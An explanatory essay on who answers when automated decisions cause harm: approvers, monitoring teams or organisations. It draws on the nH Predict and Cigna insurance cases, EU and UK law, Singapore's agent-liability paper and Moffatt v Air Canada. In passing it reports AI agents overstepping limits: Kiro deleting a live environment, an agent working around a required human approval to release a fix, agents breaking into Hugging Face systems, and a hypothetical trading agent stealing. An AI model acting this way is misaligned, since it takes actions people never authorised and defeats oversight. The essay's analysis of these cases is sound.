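# Who answers when an automated decision causes harm: the approver, the monitoring team or the organisation

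## Three forms of oversight and three places to put accountability

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people, such as whether an insurer pays for treatment, whether a bank lends, or who gets a job interview. Much of that software is now built with machine learning, in which developers fit a program to past data instead of writing its rules. When such a decision harms someone, somebody has to answer for it, and organisations tend to look to the person who approved the decision, the team monitoring the system, or the organisation as a whole. Which of them should answer depends partly on what "answering" involves. It involves several separate things, as an ordinary insurance dispute shows.

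### One refusal, four questions

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate now leads a class action over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others and projects how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The plaintiffs say the program's projection ended his cover. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that, according to the company, nH Predict was only a clinical guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is still open, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second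 Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* is dated September 2026.

The "90% error rate" that people quote from the case is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own figures, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would look again at the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the remaining refusals could be much lower than 90%, but it can't be determined from the appeals alone.

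If a refusal of this kind was wrong, the doctor who signed it can say what was in the file that day. The doctor probably can't explain why the program projected 19 days, or why naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program, set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projection. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes an order that covers both the company and the individuals involved. UnitedHealth must produce records and the names of the medical directors and care coordinators involved in refusals for 300 members, but not the source code.

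Who is to blame depends on what particular people knew and could have done. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that staff who missed the 1% target risked discipline, which makes whoever set the target a better candidate for blame than a case manager. Who should pay is a separate question. The claims that survived a February 2025 ruling, covered in Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, are contract claims. They depend on what the insurer promised and whether it delivered, so a court could order payment without deciding which employee behaved badly.

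A repair made only inside UnitedHealthcare's claims department would not help Humana's patients, because naviHealth also served Humana, another large insurer. Under the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it, while a *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. As a deployer, Humana can stop relying on the projections, but only the provider can change how the program makes them.

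*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that two of these four questions, who is to blame and who owes compensation, require different information and that neither answer entails the other. An insurer can owe money for a wrong refusal even if every employee handled it with reasonable care. A reviewer who signs without reading deserves some blame, but hardly anyone would expect that reviewer to pay for a year of nursing care. Ordinary people also seem to separate the two questions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

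Causation is also separate from accountability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses in which someone can be "responsible": as a cause, as the holder of a role with duties, as a party open to legal sanction, and morally. To count as a cause, something need only be a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The doctor's signature, the program's projection, the target and the decision to buy the program all meet this test. Meeting it makes someone only a candidate for blame or liability. Porter and colleagues warn in particular against stopping at the person causally nearest to the harm.

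People can also be required to explain a decision without being to blame for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this requirement *answerability*, meaning that others may demand your reasons whether or not you deserve their resentment. This is close to Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, the standard one in academic work. As *Follow the Norm* (2026) summarises it, accountable people or bodies owe some forum an account of what they did and why, and the forum may question them and judge the answer. But if the forum can only ask questions, the patient may still be left with a nursing bill. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) draws on a distinction between soft accountability, which is limited to the power to demand explanations, and hard accountability, which adds the power to sanction or compensate.

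Accountability in the full sense is the duty to explain a harm, accept blame or sanction where deserved, compensate for the harm and fix its cause. Liability is the part that a court or regulator can enforce. One party can hold all four duties, or they can be divided among several. The program can't hold any of them because it has no money and, as Killoran and Park argue, no capacity for intention, moral understanding or repair. They still think public anger at a machine is informative. A complaint like "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that someone designed the system in a way that removed the human's authority.

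### In, on and out of the loop

UnitedHealth's defence rests on the claim that human reviewers made the decisions and the software advised them. People usually describe such roles by placing humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they use these terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead defines the human's role causally, by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

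A human is **in the loop** if a decision process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is **on the loop** if the process produces decisions by default and the human can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first person a gate and the second a switch. In an organisation, the gate is usually an *approver*, who must consent to each decision, and the switch is usually a *monitoring team*, which watches the running system and has authority to intervene. A human is **out of the loop** when decisions take effect with nobody reviewing them or able to stop them at the time.

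When the person overseeing a system is off sick, decisions pile up if each one needs their approval, but keep going out if the system runs until they stop it.

The effect of requiring human approval then depends on which act needs it. If an insurer needs a doctor's signature to *stop* paying for care, a missing signature keeps the patient covered. If it needs one to *continue* paying, a missing signature sends the patient home. The doctor is a gate in both cases, but only the first arrangement protects the patient from delay. Baum and Laux make a related point with a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and can at most adjust the emergency braking settings beforehand. Saying that a system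 has a human in the loop therefore means little without specifying the decision.

Four arrangements strain the definitions. The table applies them to an insurer's refusals.

| Arrangement | Does the refusal take effect if the person does nothing? | Can the person stop this refusal? | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor must sign, and always does | No | Yes, on paper | In the loop |
| The refusal goes out after a day unless a nurse vetoes it | Yes | Yes, for a day | On the loop |
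| An auditor reads last month's refusals | Yes | No | Out of the loop for those refusals |
| Managers fix in advance which cases the program may refuse | Yes | No | Out of the loop for each refusal |

**The routine signature.** Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it becomes, because the decision can't take effect without it. This looks too generous. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, patients allege that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the patients asked the court in October to certify a class of 3 million people. If their account is right, a doctor signed off on every refusal but almost never used medical judgment in doing so.

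Baum and Laux accept that consequence and deal with it by separating a person's position from oversight. They define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A doctor signing once a second does not qualify. I don't think this is a flaw in the causal definition. An organisation can use that definition to identify where a person stands, but it has to establish separately whether the person does anything there.

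*No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term *nominal responsibility* for a person who is formally responsible but lacks the actual authority to intervene. Such a person may review a decision closely and still be unable to stop it. From outside, this can look the same as the defect alleged in the Cigna case, where the plaintiffs say the doctors could have said no but never looked.

**The veto window.** On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this gives the human a different kind of role, since silence blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Their treatment of batches is less clear. They class decisions "released only after batch review" as on the loop with a delay, which fits if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone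 has read it. But if release waits for the reviewer, the reviewer is a gate under their first definition.

A veto window also has to be long enough to use. If 500 refusals arrive in an hour and a nurse can read only 20 in that time, the nurse can't review most of them, even with the power to veto any one.

**Review after the decision has taken effect.** Baum and Laux also count this as on the loop, in an *asynchronous* mode, because the reviewer can still correct the process by adjusting its settings or having developers retrain it. That is accurate for the stream of decisions, but the correction comes too late for the patient whose cover has already ended. When assigning accountability, the single decision has to come first. An auditor with monthly logs can fairly answer for letting a bad pattern run into a second month, but not for failing to stop the first refusal. "On the loop" is therefore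 best kept for people who can intervene before a decision takes effect.

**Limits set in advance.** A person shapes what the system may do before it runs. Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* involvement and also place it on the loop. Others call it "over the loop", a phrase Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use for people who set objectives and review aggregate results. Every design choice constrains later behaviour, so Baum and Laux count limits as anticipatory involvement, rather than ordinary design, only if they apply to a live process in a particular setting and someone can inspect the results and revise the limits.

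Baum and colleagues say such limits contain the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the system may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions for handing a case back to a human. Their example is an AI agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a decent reason for declining each meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have endorsed that pattern, yet an approver checking one refusal at a time could pass them all. To catch it, someone has to review the week's refusals together, guided by a statement written beforehand that supervising students matters.

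### People who remain when nobody reviews

People still shape a system that has nobody in or on the loop. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) goes further, arguing that human intention constitutes every machine learning system at every layer of its design and deployment. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives an example from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody approved the step or could have interrupted it in time, but people had decided the agent's permissions, and Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule from human engineers to agents.

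This does not mean that someone always deserves blame. Blame usually requires some control over a harm and some ability to foresee it, and the people who chose a system's purpose and permissions may have had no idea that it would do this particular thing. Two problems in the philosophy of technology start from this observation, and they are easy to confuse.

The *problem of many hands* is that so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can easily say who deserves the blame. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability for software. The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the argument to machine learning and says that, if nothing changes, people will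 treat the harms as bad luck and leave the victims to bear them.

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for deserving blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) recount. He argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. When a harm involves many hands, more investigation can help because one of the many people who contributed may be culpable. In a true gap, nobody would be to blame even if we knew everything that everyone did.

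How often true responsibility gaps occur is disputed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that there are few, if any, because a human choice can always be traced. This only partly answers Matthias's argument, because tracing a choice does not show that the person who made it could have foreseen the result. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the limits owes an explanation of the harm, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Someone must then answer for the harm, which may be all that most victims need from this account, but it remains open whether anyone is to blame. The absence of blame also does not determine whether compensation or repair is owed, because blame and compensation do not entail each other.

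Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a more everyday problem. It affects both approvers and monitoring teams, and under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should remain aware of it. Baum and Laux describe a subtler, related problem. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system may come to see danger the way the system represents it, and that view will influence even a decision to override the system. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment independently. A claims reviewer who learned what a normal stay looks like from nH Predict's projections might read every file carefully and still be a weak check on nH Predict.

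### Three structures, and a pairing to test

There are three main places to put accountability. An organisation can hold the **approver** answerable for each decision they let through, or the **monitoring team** answerable for noticing trouble and stepping in. Alternatively, it can take **aggregate responsibility**, answering for all the harm the system does without first finding an individual at fault.

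The usual pairing holds the approver accountable when a human is in the loop, the monitoring team when humans are on the loop, and the organisation when humans are out of the loop. It rests on the idea that people should answer for what they had the power to prevent. The pairing doesn't follow from the definitions, so it needs to be tested. The form of oversight describes how people can affect a decision, while people choose, or a court imposes, where accountability falls, so all nine combinations are possible.

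Some mismatched pairings of oversight and accountability already exist. Nobody was in a position to stop Kiro while it ran, so under the usual pairing Amazon as a whole would be accountable. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon instead attributed the outage to "user error", saying that an engineer's permissions had been too broad. They see this as an example of what the anthropologist M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

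Darapaneni and colleagues argue for a mismatch in the opposite direction. They imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes freezing customers' accounts, with a human reviewer who handles about 300 proposals a day, which allows about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The reviewer is a gate, so the pairing would make the reviewer answerable for every wrongly frozen account. Darapaneni and colleagues instead hold the lender answerable and treat the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly. They offer this as a proposition and say that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews it.

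The pairing could also hold for one part of accountability and fail for another. In the lender's case, the reviewer might reasonably have to explain an approval and might deserve blame for a careless one. The lender would then compensate the customer, and the agent's provider would correct the fault that produced the proposal.

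## What the law already decides about who answers

The law limits an organisation's freedom to choose whether the approver, the monitoring team or the organisation as a whole answers for harm. Legislators and courts have partly settled where a person must decide or be able to intervene, who bears the loss when someone is hurt, and which defences fail. They have settled much less about who deserves blame inside the organisation. The rules also vary by country and by kind of harm.

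### Where a person must decide or be able to intervene

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

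That intervention comes after the decision. A bank relying on consent can therefore run a system with humans out of the loop, provided that someone reviews the decision when a customer asks. Outside the exceptions, the bank needs a person in the loop. A monitoring team that could have stopped a refusal but never looked at it probably isn't enough, because the refusal would still be based solely on automated processing.

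The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add a human signature. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The batch signing that patients allege against Cigna would fail that test.

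In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

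The Court's main reason was that the applicant's legal protection would otherwise have had a gap. SCHUFA would have had no duties under Article 22 because it didn't decide on the loan, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't computed.

So having a human at the end of a process doesn't establish that a human made the decision. The loan officer is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the Court looked at how much the officer's decision depended on the score. If a European insurer used nH Predict under a target like naviHealth's, the target would be good evidence that the insurer drew strongly on the projections, and the company supplying them could owe patients the Article 22 safeguards. The Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. The ruling also raises a practical problem, because a credit agency can correct a score but can't grant a loan.

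The EU's AI Act adds duties for both the provider and the deployer of any system it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

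Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. A monitoring team with a working stop control can satisfy both. Both exclude an overseer with only nominal responsibility.

Biometric identification is the exception. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are the fields most likely to use such systems.

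As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for recruitment, education and credit assessment. The law firm VdA reports a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including the ban on certain practices and, since 2 December, providers' duty to mark AI-generated content, but they don't govern who oversees a decision. A lender that says it has Article 14 oversight now is therefore describing a voluntary arrangement, though its duties under GDPR Article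 22 have been binding since 2018.

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on claims. The dispute over Gene Lokken's care might therefore have fallen outside the high-risk rules even if it had arisen in Europe.

### Whose wrong, and whose bill

The GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation that breaches it. The AI Act contains no such right, and the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. Compensation depends mainly on older law, most of it national.

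The fullest recent account of the law in England and Wales is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which covers unintended harm. Courts don't have to follow it, and very few AI liability cases have reached them, so it is best read as a prediction by well-placed lawyers of how courts would rule.

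An employer is *vicariously liable* when an employee commits a legal wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. An AI system can't commit a legal wrong because it is not a legal person, so the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The employer is still liable for a person who wrongfully uses the system. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, describes this in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* as no different from any other case of an employer answering for its staff.

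Oddly, this means that removing a human approver can make it harder for an injured person to prove a claim. If an approver carelessly passes a bad decision, the injured person can point to that carelessness, and the employer pays for it. Without an approver, there is no careless employee at that step, so the injured person must show that the organisation itself was careless, perhaps in choosing the system or in letting it run unwatched. That may not be difficult. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. But the injured person has to look for the fault further from the decision, where evidence is harder to get.

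An organisation also can't avoid liability by naming an approver as the accountable person, because the approver's negligence is what makes the organisation liable as their employer.

Some duties, called *non-delegable duties*, stay with an organisation even when it hands the work to someone else. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buying a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust can't defend itself by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that this holds even if the Trust was not negligent in allowing the tool. The Trust can then seek a contribution from the developer, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that.

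The reach of this rule is less certain than the example suggests. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points to the Supreme Court's test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a pupil hurt in a swimming lesson the council had outsourced. Under that test, the party with the duty answers for the contractor's negligence in performing the function it took on. If the developer built the tool with reasonable care and it still failed, nobody was negligent, and *Woodland* alone does not clearly make the Trust pay.

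In 1959 the House of Lords held, in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills*, that an employer was not liable for a hidden defect in a hand tool bought from a reputable supplier. Parliament changed that for employees by statute in 1969 but did nothing similar for patients. A court would probably take the taskforce's view of the hospital, since a diagnostic system does part of the hospital's own job in a way a hand tool doesn't, but a defendant could still cite *Davie* against it.

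Non-delegable duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give prisons, care homes and schools as examples. An ordinary lender or retailer is unlikely to owe its customers such a duty, so a claim against it will usually rest on contract or negligence.

### Negligence, element by element

A negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a loss that was foreseeable enough. These elements are much the same across common-law countries, where much of private law comes from court decisions. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), examines how they apply to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions over several steps. The paper draws on discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Most thought contract and negligence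 law could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation, but they disagreed on several points.

**Duty.** Using AI rarely changes whether the person nearest the victim owes a duty. A radiologist owes the patient one whether or not software helps to read the scan. It is less clear who owes a duty further up the supply chain. In the taskforce's view, the developer of the radiologist's tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A company that builds a general-purpose model probably owes none for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman notes that an application developer that has pushed out safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty, because it has taken on managing the risk. The firm doubts that developers will stop updating for this reason, since failing to update could itself be a breach.

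**Breach** is judged against what a reasonable person in the defendant's position or, for professionals, a reasonable body of the profession would have done. The taskforce thinks professionals could fall short by using an unsuitable model, by not testing its output or, in some circumstances, by not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

IMDA's group disagreed about how model developers and deployers should divide the work of guarding against risks. Some members would expect developers to handle only general risks, such as fabricated answers or leaked data, and deployers to handle the risks of a particular use. Others replied that developers have the most control over their models and should do more. Nobody could say how many safeguards are reasonable when an agent is meant to make the detailed decisions itself.

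They also discussed a real case that shows why a written safeguard may not be enough. An agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to authorise the release, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. The company's procedure required the approval, but its software did not enforce it. A court deciding whether the company took reasonable care would presumably ask why the agent's permissions allowed the workaround.

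The Singapore group was more cautious about oversight than the taskforce. It accepted that meaningful approval of every step gets harder to sustain as agents become faster and more complex, and it suggested grading oversight by risk, with monitoring for routine actions and human authorisation for significant ones. The two positions are compatible if "oversight" includes a capable monitoring team. An organisation that reads the taskforce as demanding a signature on everything could end up with signatures that reflect no meaningful review and would not persuade a court.

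The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the breach. With an agent, the cause could be the user's instruction, the model, a connected tool, or the way a developer joined them together, and each may come from a different company. English courts can relax the test in some cases. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the taskforce's example, in which two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution past a threshold. Each plant contributed materially to the damage, which can be enough to establish causation. Courts may also draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep the relevant records.

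Opinion in Singapore was divided on whether such tools suffice. Some members thought that difficulties of proof are nothing new. Others thought that AI agents raise unique difficulties, because a claimant would have to examine training data as well as code, and there is no settled measure of how much data is enough to train a model properly. The written reasoning that many agents produce is not fully reliable evidence either, since it may not match how the model reached its decision.

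The pessimists have the stronger argument, at least for claimants without much money. The waste-plant rule applies only when the court already knows that both plants were negligent. A patient who can't discover what went wrong inside a program can't show a breach, and a relaxed test of causation doesn't help without one. The rule about missing records does help, and it gives deployers a strong reason to keep records.

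Unpredictable behaviour also raises the question of whether an agent's own "choice" breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous is usually still liable, even if the child's deliberate act causes the harm.

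**Foreseeability** is the part of negligence that is hardest to apply to unpredictable agents. A defendant is liable only for harm of a foreseeable type, and people who deploy an agent often can't foresee what it will do. Some of IMDA's members answered that they don't have to. In law, foreseeing *that* harm might occur matters for duty, and foreseeing the *type* of harm matters for how much the defendant must pay, but foreseeing the *manner* in which it comes about is generally irrelevant.

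The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

IMDA's members applied the same reasoning to a company that deploys a trading agent. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it would foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, if only by trading badly. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm, so the company is liable.

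Much depends on how broadly the court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" covers almost anything a trading agent could do wrong, while "loss from bad trades" excludes theft. The group acknowledged that the distinction can be fine. The taskforce's wording seems to turn on the kind of act instead. As Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it, a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Theft by a trading agent might be an unforeseeable kind of act even though financial loss is a foreseeable type of harm. The taskforce may only have been writing compactly, but a defendant would prefer its wording to the Singapore group's.

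Some members argued more boldly that, because everyone now knows agents behave in unexpected ways, anyone who builds or deploys one has foreseen unpredictability itself and accepted the risk. On this view, giving an agent more autonomy is a design choice, and whoever makes it is responsible for the consequences. Taken literally, this would make nearly every harm by an agent foreseeable, so the foreseeability test would barely distinguish one case from another. A weaker version is more persuasive. Once a particular kind of misbehaviour is public knowledge, it is foreseeable. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts how OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could expect a capable agent to break into a computer.

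Matthias's responsibility gap is smaller in law than in philosophy, because a court mostly asks whether the maker or operator could have foreseen the type of damage, rather than the machine's behaviour. An insurer that uses a program to end patients' care early can foresee that some of them will deteriorate or run up large bills, whatever the reason for a particular projection. A gap remains where an agent causes a type of harm that nobody could have foreseen. IMDA's group left open who should bear that loss, treating it as a policy question.

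### Liability without fault

*Strict liability* avoids some of these problems because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends it to software, including AI systems, for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products that were on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

A claimant under the directive must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. This partly addresses the worry about evidence in Singapore. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss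 of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it excludes a wrongly refused loan or a nursing bill. However, a patient whose health worsened because a defective program ended their care might have a claim.

Liability here falls chiefly on the manufacturer, which for AI usually means the provider. A deployer is normally not liable unless it substantially modifies the product. The hospital's non-delegable duty, by contrast, places liability on the deployer, so a patient in a country with both rules could pursue two organisations. A manufacturer can also avoid liability for an unpredictable defect by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover it, unless the member state has removed that defence.

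The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies when AI is part of a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not when a company supplies it as pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has announced a review. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, told the taskforce that its draft was misleading on this subject, because AI will make it harder to identify the correct defendant in a product case. Singapore's product liability laws don't cover losses from AI. Some members of IMDA's group saw an analogy in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century rule that makes a landowner liable when something dangerous escapes from their land, but others were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things.

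### Defences that fail

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't give the discount retroactively, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won about C$800 in February 2024.

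The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it a remarkable submission, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to check one page against another.

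*Moffatt v Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and the sum was too small to call for much legal argument. It has still become the standard citation, probably because the defence was so bold. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. The UKJT reasons similarly that a court will probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A&O Shearman adds that a clear warning that the output is AI-generated and unreviewed could make this less likely. The tribunal in *Moffatt* had no such warning to consider, so its decision does not settle the effect of disclaimers.

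California has a similar rule in statute. Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

The statute removes one defence but creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can bring evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A lender whose agent wrongly froze an account can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do that. These arguments are so similar that judges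 will have to work out where the forbidden one ends and the permitted one begins. The statute takes the defence away from both provider and deployer, so it doesn't settle which of them is responsible.

Suppliers have their own defence, which is that they only provided a tool and the customer made the decision. SCHUFA made this argument in Europe and lost. In the United States, it is being challenged in *Mobley v. Workday*. A federal court in California allowed a job applicant to proceed on the theory that a company selling hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent, but the ruling did not decide the claim.

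### A proposed US law on hacking by agents

Crimes and some civil claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, but when an agent does something unexpected, it is not obvious whose knowledge or intention to examine. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced an early form of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a technical failure led one trading program to sell cryptocurrency to another party at about 250 times the market rate. The buyer's side wanted the trades cancelled, arguing that the seller knew they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that he had not known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error. IMDA's group doubted that the majority's method would work for an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

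The same problem arises under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. A company whose agent breaks into a server may not have known about it. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to address this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block either operators or developers.

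The part covering developers resembles negligence with criminal penalties. The part covering operators is stranger, because recklessness is a state of mind and the summary attributes it to the agent. A court would have to find that a person was reckless, or treat a pattern of behaviour as reckless regardless of who intended it. Speakers at a panel in Washington that month warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer just because an agent had committed an unlawful act (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

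The bill is not law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among the proposals on 18 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Even if the bill passed, it would cover only hacking, so the ordinary rules would still apply to a wrongly refused loan or a patient sent home too early.

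| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA (EU) | Serious decisions need real human involvement, or an exception; a score can itself be the decision | How much reliance on a score is "strong" |
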